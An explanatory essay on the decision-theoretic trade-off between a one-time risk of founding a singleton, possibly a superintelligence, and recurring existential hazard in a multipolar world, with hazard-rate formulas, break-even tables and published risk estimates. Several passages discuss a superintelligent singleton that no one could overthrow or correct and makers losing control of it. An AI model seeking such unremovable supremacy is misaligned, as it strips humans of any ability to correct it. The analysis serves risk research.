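# Weighing a one-time singleton gamble against ongoing existential hazard

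## State risk, transition risk and the choice to be made

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in *What is a singleton?* (2006). A singleton could be a democratic world government, a global dictatorship, or a superintelligence (a machine that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task) that no rival could overpower. The alternative is a multipolar world, like today's, in which several independent powers persist and none can control the rest.

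Some people who study long-run risk think humanity would be safer under a good singleton. But founding one could go terribly wrong, especially if the singleton is a machine and its builders misjudge its goals. Humanity therefore has to weigh a large, one-time danger against a smaller one that comes back every century for as long as the world has many powers.

Both options risk existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Scholars still argue over the exact definition, but Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, found that most include extinction and few limit the term to it. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), described two other forms in an interview with Andy Fitch: a collapse so complete that people could never rebuild civilisation, and a "world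 in chains", where a totalitarian regime takes over the globe and humanity may never escape it. A pandemic that killed a billion people but left the rest able to recover would be a global catastrophe, not an existential one.

This comparison depends heavily on how broad the definition is. If it covered only extinction, a permanent tyranny would count as a successful singleton, and the gamble would look safer than it is.

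### State risk and transition risk

The comparison depends on the distinction between state risks and transition risks, which Bostrom drew in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition. Asteroids are the standard example. Without any means of deflecting them, a large one is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is an extra year in which it could happen. Bostrom's small-scale example is a soldier with his head above the parapet. The longer he keeps it there, the more likely a sniper is to shoot him.

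A transition risk, which Bostrom calls a "step risk", is one that the world incurs once, in passing from one condition to another, and that ends when the transition is over. He compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. His main example is the first superintelligence. If it rose to power quickly, the danger would depend on how people had prepared, and it might matter very little whether the rise took twenty milliseconds or twenty hours.

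Ord took up the distinction in chapter 7 of *The Precipice*. The EA Forum's entry *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom with originating it but also cites a 2013 mention by Nick Beckstead, which predates both books.

The same entry links state risks with nature and transition risks with human activity, and infers that most of the danger today comes from moving into new conditions. This is roughly right, but it would mislead anyone thinking about singletons, because the kind of state risk a singleton is supposed to end is human-made. Bostrom's example is that the longer the world remains an international anarchy, the greater the cumulative chance of a nuclear war or some other war that destroys civilisation.

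A world of many powers also faces transition risks, because it keeps inventing things and each dangerous invention is a small transition of its own. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) discusses a "Russian roulette" model by the economist Charles Jones, in which every new technology carries a chance of catastrophe. If inventions arrive at a fairly steady pace, their combined risk over a long period looks much like a state risk, and a single rate per century can represent both, though that rate changes if the pace does.

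### What follows about haste

State risk is a reason to leave a hazardous condition soon, because each century spent in it increases the total chance of ruin. Bostrom adds that hurrying makes sense only if there is a realistic prospect of reaching a later era in which the remaining risks are much smaller.

Transition risk gives no general reason to hurry or to wait, because it depends on how well prepared people are when they take the step, and extra time may or may not improve their preparation. Bostrom thinks extra time would help with superintelligence, since researchers would have longer to work out how to control it. He also judges the present state risk to be low enough that a decade's delay would add very little danger.

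*Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, records an objection from Kenzi Amodei to that second judgement. Astronomers can detect something like 10²² stars and have seen no sign of an alien civilisation, so some step between a bare star and a civilisation spread across space must be extremely hard to get past. This step is called the Great Filter. If it lies ahead of humanity, something usually stops civilisations at about our stage. A runaway superintelligence is a poor candidate, because it would spread through space itself and be as visible as its makers would have been. The lack of visible civilisations would therefore suggest that other dangers strike before superintelligence arrives and that state risk is higher than Bostrom supposes.

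The argument depends on the hard step being ahead of us. If the hard step was the origin of life, the silent sky has no bearing on the next few centuries. One participant in the reading group also noted that a superintelligence could wipe out its makers and then never expand into space, so the silence would not rule out such a catastrophe.

Founding a singleton involves both kinds of risk, since it is a transition meant to lower a state risk. Anders Sandberg analysed this combination in *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (2017) and concluded that such a transition is better made sooner, provided that moving it forward does not make it more dangerous. Humanity might reasonably put off for ever a transition that would leave the state risk unchanged.

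### Hazard rates

To compare the two kinds of risk, one needs a measure of the risk that keeps coming back. The usual one is the hazard rate, written λ here: the rate at which catastrophe strikes a world that has survived so far. (Trammell and Aschenbrenner write it as δ, a letter that other authors keep for the discount rate.)

Suppose the hazard is constant at λ per century. Over a very short stretch of time dt, the chance of catastrophe is λ·dt, so the chance of still being there at the end is 1 − λ·dt. Multiply together all the short stretches in t centuries, make them ever shorter, and the product approaches

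S(t) = e^(−λt),

where S(t) is the probability of surviving for t centuries. If the hazard changes over time, the total hazard accumulated up to t replaces λt in the exponent.

In Sandberg's simplest model, the hazard rate is the frequency of disasters multiplied by the chance that each one is fatal to the species. Bostrom describes a hypothetical weapon that would give every later war a one-in-ten chance of ending in existential catastrophe. The hazard would be 0.1 per century if such a war happened once a century, and 0.01 per century if it happened once every ten centuries.

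Most published estimates are not hazard rates. They are probabilities over a period, such as "a 1% risk this century". If r is the probability of catastrophe within one century, then 1 − r is the probability of surviving it, which must equal e^(−λ). So

λ = −ln(1 − r).

For r = 1% this gives λ = 0.01005, which is practically the same number. For r = 1 in 6, the figure for total existential risk this century that Ord gave in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), it gives λ = 0.182, noticeably more than 0.167. (Ord's figure includes the transition to advanced AI, so it would be a mistake to read it as a pure state risk. The conversion is only arithmetic.)

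Converting probabilities to hazard rates is useful because rates can be added across periods, while adding probabilities gives the wrong total. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 6 per century, adding the probabilities over ten centuries gives an impossible 167%. Adding the hazard rates gives 1.82, which corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−1.82), or about 84%. At 1% per century, adding the probabilities gives 10% instead of the correct 9.6%. The error is harmless for small risks and short periods, but it grows as either increases. Rates from separate causes also add, so a hazard can be split into the part that a singleton could remove and the part that it could not.

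A small rate of risk adds up to a large total risk over a long enough period. Ord illustrates this with the history of our species. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, and at a 1% risk of extinction in each, the chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion. The natural risk must therefore be far below 1% per century, assuming that it has not been rising.

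### Years and centuries

Mixing units is the easiest way to ruin the comparison. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) gives a more careful version of Ord's argument, with annual results. It puts the yearly probability of natural extinction almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, and probably below 1 in 87,000, based on the survival of *Homo sapiens*. Based on the longer record of the whole genus *Homo*, the yearly figure is probably below 1 in 870,000.

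Estimates of human-made risk usually cover a century. A natural risk of 1 in 870,000 per year is about 1 in 8,700 per century, so a human-made risk of 1% per century is 87 times as large. Comparing the two figures without converting the units would give a ratio of 8,700. Mistaking an annual risk for a per-century one is just as bad, because a risk of 1% per year over a century amounts to a 63% chance of catastrophe.

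### Why a singleton might help, and why it might not

In the 2006 paper, Bostrom's main reason for wanting a singleton "of a good type" is that it would solve certain coordination problems that may have no solution in a world with many independent agencies at the top. In an arms race, for example, each power might prefer that everyone go slowly with a dangerous technology, but they all go fast because none can be sure that the others will hold back. A singleton would have no rivals to race against. *Superintelligence* lists wars, technology races, harmful forms of competition and tragedies of the commons (cases where each party's self-interest ruins something they all share) among the things a singleton would end.

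He also expects superintelligence to deal with most natural hazards and to make fewer careless mistakes than people do. Those benefits come from the intelligence, not from there being only one power, so a multipolar world with superintelligent machines could deflect asteroids too. Crediting the singleton with all of them overstates the benefits of the gamble, unless the only alternative to a superintelligent singleton is a world without superintelligence.

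By definition, a singleton can prevent threats to its own supremacy, so no one can replace it if it turns out badly. Ord's world in chains is a singleton that failed in this way. In a multipolar world, a bad government can at least fall or lose to a better one. Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and in *Superintelligence* he warns that basing a machine's final values on present-day moral beliefs would lock in those beliefs' errors. Even a singleton that starts well could go wrong later, so success does not eliminate the hazard.

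### The choice and the base case

In its simplest form, the choice arises only once. One option is to try to found the singleton and accept the establishment risk, p, the probability that the attempt ends in existential catastrophe. If the attempt succeeds, the world faces the residual hazard, λ1, from then on. The other option is to decline and continue to face the baseline hazard, λ0.

The baseline hazard is λ0 = m + b, where m is the removable hazard that a successful singleton would end and b is the background risk that remains whichever option people choose. The residual hazard is λ1 = s + b, where s is any continuing hazard the singleton itself adds. This simple form treats the founding as instantaneous and both hazards as constant, and it omits the option of declining now and trying later.

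One set of numbers, the base case, will serve for working through the problem:

| Input | Symbol | Base case |
|---|---|---|
| Establishment risk | p | 10%, once |
| Baseline hazard, without a singleton | λ0 | 1% per century |
| Residual hazard, after a successful founding | λ1 | 0.01% per century |

These are round figures, not anyone's estimates. The residual hazard is rather favourable to the singleton. It is slightly below the tightest of the three bounds on natural extinction risk (about 0.0115% per century), so it leaves little room for the singleton's own failures unless natural risk is well under that bound or the singleton also reduces natural risk.

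The table's 10% for the gamble and 1% for the ongoing hazard cannot be compared directly, because p is a probability and λ0 is a rate per unit of time. Comparing them requires specifying how many centuries are at stake. Sandberg suggests plotting the probability of survival on a logarithmic scale against time. Declining the gamble leaves a constant hazard, which appears as a straight line sloping downwards. Accepting it brings a transition risk, which appears as an immediate vertical drop to 90%, followed by a nearly flat line.

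After one century, the world that declined the gamble has a 99% chance of having survived, and the world that took it has a 90% chance. After a thousand centuries, the world that took the gamble still has an 81% chance, while the chance for the world that declined it is below 1 in 20,000.

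## The break-even calculation for a now-or-never choice

Somewhere between the first century and the thousandth, the survival curves of the two worlds must cross. Finding where they cross takes only school algebra in the simple form of the choice, with constant hazards and a single chance to act. (Real hazards change and people can often wait, and both facts alter the answer.)

It is harder to decide what makes one option better than the other. The standard could be humanity's chance of surviving to a chosen date or the expected length of its future. In the base case, the largest establishment risk worth accepting is 9.4% if the goal is for humanity to survive the next ten centuries, and 99% if the goal is the longest expected future.

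### Survival to a chosen horizon

Choose a horizon N centuries away. A world that declines reaches it with probability e^(−λ0·N). A world that gambles must first get through the founding, which has probability 1 − p, and then through N centuries of the residual hazard. The gamble gives the better chance when

(1 − p)·e^(−λ1·N) > e^(−λ0·N).

Dividing both sides by e^(−λ1·N) leaves 1 − p > e^(−(λ0 − λ1)·N). The two options are equally good when the sides are equal, so the break-even risk is

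p* = 1 − e^(−(λ0 − λ1)·N).

If the establishment risk is known and the horizon is not, taking logarithms of the same equation gives the break-even horizon:

N* = −ln(1 − p)/(λ0 − λ1).

The numerator of this fraction is the one-time risk converted into accumulated hazard, using the same formula that converts a risk per century into a rate. A 10% risk converts to 0.105. The denominator is the hazard that the singleton removes each century, which is 0.0099 in the base case. Dividing 0.105 by 0.0099 gives about 10.6, the number of centuries of protection needed to offset the risk of founding the singleton.

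| Centuries from now | Chance of having survived, gamble declined | Chance of having survived, gamble taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 89.9% |
| 10.6 | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| 100 | 36.8% | 89.1% |

For small risks, the break-even time is roughly the establishment risk divided by the baseline hazard. Here that gives 10% ÷ 1% = 10 centuries, close to the true figure. The approximation gets worse as the establishment risk rises. At 50%, it gives 50 centuries, but the correct answer is about 70.

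The break-even horizon depends heavily on the baseline hazard. If the hazard is 0.1% per century instead of 1%, the gamble takes about 117 centuries to break even, roughly the time since the last ice age ended. If it is 9%, the gamble breaks even in about 1.2 centuries, and some children born today might live to see it. People who agree on how dangerous the founding would be can therefore disagree about whether the gamble would break even within any period they care about.

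The residual hazard matters much less, as long as it is well below the baseline. Raising it tenfold, to 0.1% per century, lengthens the break-even horizon only from 10.6 to 11.7 centuries. If the residual hazard equals or exceeds the baseline, the gamble never breaks even.

Background risk, such as an asteroid that would strike with or without the singleton, does not affect this test. It is part of both hazards, so it cancels, and the difference between them is m − s, the hazard the singleton removes minus the hazard it adds.

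### Expected duration

The other standard needs no horizon. The expected duration of a world is the average length of its future, weighted by probability. Each short stretch of time dt adds dt multiplied by the chance that the world is still there to live through it. With a constant hazard λ, adding up all the stretches gives

∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) dt = 1/λ.

A world that declines the gamble can therefore expect to last 1/λ0, or 100 centuries. A world that takes it has a 90% chance of a future that averages 1/λ1, or 10,000 centuries, and a 10% chance of no future at all. Its expected duration is 9,000 centuries. In general the gamble gives (1 − p)/λ1, and setting this equal to 1/λ0 gives

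p* = 1 − λ1/λ0.

In the base case this is 1 − 0.01/1, or 99%. A 1% chance of 10,000 centuries has the same expected duration as declining.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom applies the same formula to individual people. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if superintelligence brought medicine that held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence immediately or never, launching would lengthen the average remaining life as long as the chance of killing everyone was below about 97%. If quality of life stays the same, this threshold is one minus the ratio of the later death rate to the earlier one, which is the duration test with death rates in place of hazard rates.

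Bostrom objects to comparing the launch of superintelligence to Russian roulette. He prefers to compare it to surgery on a patient with advanced heart disease, who might die on the operating table but will die fairly soon without the operation.

The 97% threshold does not carry over when the formula is applied to humanity as a whole. It is that high because his paper counts only the interests of people alive today, who will all die within decades anyway and so have little to lose. Humanity has no fixed lifespan, and at a baseline hazard of 1% per century it would be risking an expected 100 centuries. The threshold also depends on how many years the gamble could add. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

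### The Simple Model

Philosophers usually do this calculation in whole centuries. This discrete version comes from Ord's *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction* (2014) and Adamczewski's *The expected value of the long-term future* (2017). (A 2018 manuscript of Adamczewski's paper is under the name Thomas M. Sittler.) David Thorstad named it the Simple Model in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022).

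The model has three assumptions. Every century of human existence has the same value, v. The risk of catastrophe in each century is always r. Every catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value follows it. Humanity gets the value of the i-th century only if it survives all the centuries up to and including that one, which has probability (1 − r)^i. The expected value of the future is therefore

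V = v·[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth only four times as much as one century if the risk is 20% per century, but 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

If the base-case hazards are treated as probabilities per century, the future of a world that declines the gamble is worth 99v. The gamble is worth 0.9 × 9,999v, or about 8,999v. The break-even risk is 99.01%, compared with 99% in the continuous version. The figures differ slightly because the Simple Model assigns no value to the part of its final century that a world survives.

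Ord and Adamczewski mainly addressed a different question, which was how much it is worth to reduce the risk in the present century alone. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv, whatever the initial risk, so even eliminating it would gain only one extra century's worth of value. As Thorstad points out, halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk. When the risk is high, there is more of it to remove but a shorter expected future to save, and the two effects cancel.

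A singleton would escape this limit because it would lower the risk in every later century as well. Thorstad works out that cutting the risk by a fraction f in all centuries is worth

[f/(1 − f)]·(v/r).

In the base case, the singleton cuts a 1% risk by 99%, a gain of 99 × 100v, or 9,900v. There is also a 10% chance of losing the whole improved future, an expected loss of about 1,000v. The net gain is about 8,900v, and nearly all of it depends on the protection lasting.

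Thorstad doubts that anything people do now could have such a lasting effect. He asks whether institutions founded today to combat risk could last, or leave successors, for millions of years. If they removed all risk for N centuries and then failed, the gain would be only N centuries' worth of value. Someone who believes in the singleton can reply that it is, by definition, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. But being able to prevent threats today does not imply being able to prevent them for 10,000 centuries, or a million years.

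### Why the two tests disagree

Unlike the survival test, the duration test counts everything after the horizon. In the base case, the gamble offers 9,000 expected centuries, but only about 90 of them fall within the first hundred centuries and about 860 within the first thousand. Half fall after century 6,931, which is more than twice as far in the future as the origin of *Homo sapiens* is in the past.

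These figures describe when the expected centuries occur, which is easily confused with how long particular worlds last. Adamczewski's formula shows that at 1% per century, half of the expected duration falls within the first 69 centuries. He describes this half as coming from worlds that last 69 centuries or less, but much of it belongs to worlds that last far longer. Worlds that end within 69 centuries supply only about 15% of the expected duration, while worlds that last up to about 168 centuries supply half.

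A third measure, the expected number of centuries lived before a horizon, lies between the two tests and helps show how they are related. It counts every century lived, like the duration test, but stops at a chosen date, like the survival test. The table gives the largest establishment risk worth accepting in the base case.

| Horizon in centuries | Break-even risk, chance of surviving to the horizon | Break-even risk, expected centuries lived before the horizon |
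|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 9.4% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 62.8% | 36.5% |
| 1,000 | above 99.9% | 89.5% |
| 10,000 | above 99.9% | 98.4% |

As the horizon lengthens, the right-hand column approaches the duration test's 99%. It rises more slowly than the middle column because the world that gambles must first make up the expected centuries it loses early on. With an establishment risk of 10%, that world takes 10.6 centuries to match the survival chance of the world that doesn't gamble. By then it is behind in expected centuries lived, and it doesn't catch up until about century 21.7.

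The survival test depends on the difference between the two hazards, and the duration test on their ratio. Suppose that both worlds faced an extra background risk of 1% per century, making the baseline hazard 2% and the residual hazard 1.01%. The break-even horizon would still be 10.6 centuries. But the break-even risk under the duration test would fall from 99% to 49.5%, because even a successful singleton would last only about 99 centuries on average, compared with 50 for the world that declined the gamble.

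A very small residual hazard has the opposite effect. Cutting it from 0.01% to 0.001% per century leaves the break-even horizon almost unchanged, at 10.5 centuries, but multiplies the expected duration after a success by ten. If the residual hazard were zero, the expected duration would be infinite, and any chance of founding the singleton, however slight, would be worth taking. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's paper, acknowledges that eliminating all future risk would have infinite value in the Simple Model, but adds that no proposed intervention could do it. That seems right. The duration test therefore depends most heavily on the residual hazard, which is also the hardest number to know, since nobody has observed a world with a hazard of 0.01% per century, or a singleton of any kind.

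### Choosing a standard

If every century is equally valuable, and the right choice is the one with the highest expected value, then expected duration is the correct measure. It needs no cut-off date, and it counts however long a world lasts before it ends. The survival test, by contrast, treats a world that ends a year before the horizon the same as one that ends tomorrow.

Adamczewski makes a similar complaint about what he, following Ord, calls the "trivial model", which multiplies the value of humanity reaching its full potential by the probability that it gets there. The model assigns no value to surviving for a thousand centuries and then dying out, though that would surely be better than nothing. He also warns that people may mistake the risk for this century for the total risk of never reaching that potential, which would make the future look far safer than it is.

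Making the horizon infinite does not avoid the need to choose one, because with constant hazards above zero, both worlds have no chance of surviving forever. A very distant horizon also produces odd results. According to a summary of Thorstad's *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, humanity has a serious chance of lasting a billion years only if the risk is very low. Even a chance of one in a hundred million requires a risk of only one or two in a million per century. The base case's residual hazard is far higher, so even after a successful founding, the chance of lasting a billion years would be less than 1 in 10^434. Declining gives a still smaller chance, so the survival test would favour the gamble at practically any establishment risk, even though the chance of survival it offers is too small for anyone to care about.

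There are still good reasons to use the survival test with a moderate horizon. The hazard estimates need to hold only until that horizon. A forecast for ten centuries is already very speculative, and the duration test requires one for ten thousand centuries. The horizon also need not be arbitrary. If both worlds would be equally safe and equally good after some date, the chance of reaching that date would matter most. Adamczewski describes one way this could happen, in which humanity reaches "technological maturity" by inventing every major technology that is possible and surviving them all.

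The duration test also conflicts with what most people would think about extreme gambles. At its 99% threshold, 99 attempts in 100 would end in catastrophe at the founding, and the remaining one would have to make up for all of them. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people. According to common sense, no future would be good enough to justify giving up a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% risk of extinction.

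That case differs from the singleton gamble, since declining the gamble guarantees nothing and leaves humanity in a world far from utopia. But the intuition still counts against valuing the ten-thousandth century as much as the first. One way to accommodate it is to assume an upper limit on how good the future can be, so that extra centuries add less and less as the total approaches that limit. The break-even risk would then fall below 99%, by an amount that depends on the limit.

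Neither test accounts for what life in the surviving world is like. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a strong world government that would cut this century's risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would make the future 5% less valuable for all time through authoritarian control and a loss of diversity. This government would be the better choice by both the survival test and a simple count of expected centuries. It is still a bad choice, because it gives up 5% of the future's value to avoid a 1% chance of losing all of it.

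The choice between the two tests matters more when the establishment risk is higher. At 10%, the tests conflict in the base case only if the horizon is shorter than 10.6 centuries, so anyone who cares about humanity's survival beyond the next thousand years or so gets the same answer from both. At 70%, they conflict at every horizon up to about 122 centuries, and people who agree on all three inputs could still reasonably disagree about whether to take the gamble.

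## Estimating the ongoing hazard without a singleton

Both tests need a value for the baseline hazard. The base case uses 1% per century only because it is a round number. Published estimates of the risk over roughly the next century range from about 1% to about 19%. Most are educated guesses, because no one has a record of other technological civilisations to show how many failed.

To estimate the baseline hazard, one must decide which risks a singleton would remove, whether to count the danger from AI as part of the status quo or the gamble, and which risks will persist into the next century. Even a perfect estimate of this century's risk would leave these questions open, and the answers can change the baseline more than the choice of whose estimate to trust.

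### Ord's estimates

In *The Precipice*, Ord gave his best guess at the chance that each kind of risk would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

| Source of risk | Chance in the next hundred years |
|---|---|
| Natural risks (asteroids, volcanoes, exploding stars) | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
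| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

"Unaligned AI" roughly means AI whose goals conflict with what people want. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a 2020 post by the forum user MichaelA, explains that the "other" row covers dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments.

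Excluding AI, the rows add up to roughly 9%, or 9.1% per century if each is converted to a hazard rate before adding. About 96% of that hazard comes from engineered pandemics and the two catch-all rows. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together contribute only 0.3 percentage points. If 9.1% replaced the base case's 1%, the gamble would break even after 1.2 centuries instead of 10.6.

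Ord warned that each figure "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which MichaelA thought surprisingly precise for such a subject. Even within that range, the time the gamble would take to break even varies from about 40 years, if all the non-AI figures are three times too low, to 350 years, if they are all three times too high.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord reassessed four of the risks. He thought climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, but that it was unclear whether the risks from pandemics and AI had gone up or down. He gave no new numbers because he had mostly rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of ten, and no risk had changed by that much.

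Ord thought climate risk had fallen partly because countries' emissions were heading well below the worst scenario, and partly because scientists had narrowed the range for how strongly the climate responds to carbon. Only the first change is evidence that a world of many powers can reduce its own hazard, because people brought it about. The second was a discovery that the risk had been lower all along. He also thought nuclear risk had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States was two years from expiring, and he expected stockpiles to grow.

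In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) say that Ord's total involves some guesswork, and they report Thorstad's criticism that Ord's figures for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high. They also note that a 2008 survey of specialists gave a similar total, a 19% risk of extinction before 2100. But people in a small field influence one another, so this agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

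### The part with a track record

Natural extinction is the only part of the hazard with a long record. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* uses that record to rule out any constant extinction rate that would have made our survival too unlikely.

At the paper's cautious bound, 1 in 14,000 per year, the chance of *Homo sapiens* lasting its 200,000 years would have been about one in a million. At the moderate bound, 1 in 87,000, it would have been one in ten. The tighter bound from the genus *Homo* applies the same one-in-ten standard to two million years. (The one in ten is the chance of the evidence given the rate, so it does not mean there is a 90% chance that the true rate is lower. That would require a starting view of which rates were plausible.)

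Survivorship bias could distort this estimate, because nobody could do the calculation unless their ancestors had survived, whatever the true risk. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall examined this bias by modelling how long a species takes to become capable of science. If the extinction rate were high and that time varied, the few species that survived long enough to do science would usually have developed it quickly, and so would have a short history. A long history is therefore still evidence of a low rate. In their simplest model, the bias loosens the bounds on the rate by less than a factor of two.

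We could learn almost nothing from the record if science always took close to 200,000 years to develop, because then no observer could have a short history. The paper argues against such a fixed schedule by noting that some African communities had art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before modern human behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. It also checks the bounds against fossils. The highest median estimate it cites for mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or 0.018% per century, is well within the bounds based on *Homo sapiens* alone.

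This evidence covers only extinction, and only from causes that have stayed constant or become less dangerous. It puts no limit on the chance of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also cite the risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that modern civilisation is fragile in ways our ancestors' way of life was not, so an old hazard could do new kinds of damage.

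For the singleton calculation, the bound mainly shows that natural risk is a very small part of the baseline hazard. Nuclear weapons alone could pose a greater risk. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, as the paper supposes for illustration, the lower of his odds would imply a 1 in 3,000 risk of extinction in that year. This is a third of the risk Ord assigns to nuclear war for a whole century.

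### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get better estimates by having forecasters argue with one another. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in AI, nuclear weapons and other relevant subjects, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Over four stages, they made forecasts alone and then in teams, explaining their reasons and revising their numbers.

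The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, defines extinction here as a population below 5,000 and breaks the forecasts down by cause. The superforecasters gave 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.0043% for causes unrelated to human activity, while the AI experts gave 3% for AI. A separate survey after the tournament gave 0.01% for engineered pathogens.

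That last figure is more than 300 times smaller than Ord's. Some of the gap arises because Ord also counts permanent collapse and dystopia, and because his period ends about twenty years later. But Ord and the superforecasters also rank the risks differently. Ord thinks engineered pandemics are about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters think nuclear war is about seven times as dangerous as engineered pathogens.

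Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the study, that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the groups' answers to 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It finds that they were about equally accurate overall and that both underestimated progress in AI.

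The organisers rewarded participants for correctly predicting each other's answers on forecasts that nobody could check for decades. Participants who did this best gave lower estimates of extinction risk, which might be a reason to trust the low estimates. However, Hadshar notes that the superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting the answers of other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have often discussed forecasts with each other.

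The high estimates are also open to doubt. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute announcement, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that focuses heavily on existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another comment cites a survey of the public in which estimates were six orders of magnitude lower when people were asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less suggestible, but no one had tested them.

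These forecasts cover about 78 years. Converted to rates per century, the superforecasters' 1% becomes 1.3% and the experts' 6% becomes 7.9%. With the base case's other inputs, the gamble breaks even after 8.2 centuries at the superforecasters' rate, 1.3 centuries at the experts' rate, and about 0.6 centuries using Ord's total of 1 in 6. All three results assume that the whole risk recurs every century and that a singleton would remove nearly all of it, including the risk from AI.

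### Which risks a singleton could remove

War between nuclear powers is the clearest example of a removable risk, because a world with a singleton has no rival great powers. A rebellion could still use nuclear weapons, but that risk counts towards the singleton's own hazard. Climate change and other environmental damage are also good candidates, since much of the difficulty is in getting many countries to restrain themselves.

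Engineered pandemics are harder to classify. A singleton could shut down governments' biological weapons programmes. But ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins point out that advances in biology are reducing the money, skill and equipment needed to make a dangerous pathogen, so small groups may eventually be able to do it. They give the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to weaponise anthrax. A singleton would be impossible to overthrow, but that would not help it find a hidden laboratory. To remove this risk, it would need to supervise biology very closely worldwide or have excellent defences against disease.

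Dystopia is a special case because a singleton that prevented other tyrannies could become one itself. Anyone who credits the singleton with removing the risk of tyranny therefore has to count the risk of a tyrannical singleton, either in the establishment risk or in the singleton's own hazard.

The table uses Ord's 9.1% as the baseline and shows what happens as the singleton removes more of it. The middle column assumes a 10% establishment risk.

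| What the singleton removes | Break-even horizon | Break-even risk, expected duration |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage (0.3% per century) | 35 centuries | 3.3% |
| Those risks and engineered pandemics (3.7% per century) | 2.9 centuries | 40% |
| Everything except 0.01% per century | 1.2 centuries | 99.9% |

In the first row, taking the gamble at a 10% establishment risk lowers expected duration. After 35 centuries, survival becomes more likely with the gamble than without it, but by then the chance is only about 4% either way. A high total hazard strongly supports a singleton only if the singleton could deal with the risks that make up most of that hazard.

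### Where AI risk belongs

If the singleton is a superintelligence, the establishment risk is mainly the danger that its makers lose control of it or give it the wrong goals. Ord's 1 in 10 for unaligned AI covers much the same danger. Someone who sets the establishment risk at 10% and also takes Ord's full 1 in 6 as the baseline hazard may be including the risk of building a superintelligence in the status quo, which does not involve building one. This makes the gamble look better than it is. Removing AI from the baseline lengthens the break-even horizon from about 0.6 centuries to 1.2 on Ord's figures, and from 8.2 centuries to about 13 on the superforecasters' figures.

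Where to count the risk from superintelligence depends on what would happen if people declined the gamble. If no one would then build superintelligence, its risk belongs only in p. If the proposed singleton is a world government that would prevent anyone from building dangerous AI, the risk belongs in the baseline, and p should cover the political and military dangers of founding that government.

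A more awkward possibility is that rival developers would build superintelligence anyway. Declining then carries a one-time AI risk of its own, which can be called q. If founding the singleton forestalls the rival projects, the gamble breaks even when

(1 − p)·e^(−λ1·N) = (1 − q)·e^(−λ0·N),

which gives

N* = [ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − p)]/(λ0 − λ1).

In the base case, with p at 10% and q at 5%, the break-even horizon falls from 10.6 centuries to 5.5. If q is also 10%, the gamble breaks even immediately. AI risk can legitimately appear on both sides of the comparison because both options face it. But q must not also be included in λ0, since that would count the same transition risk against the world that declined in every century.

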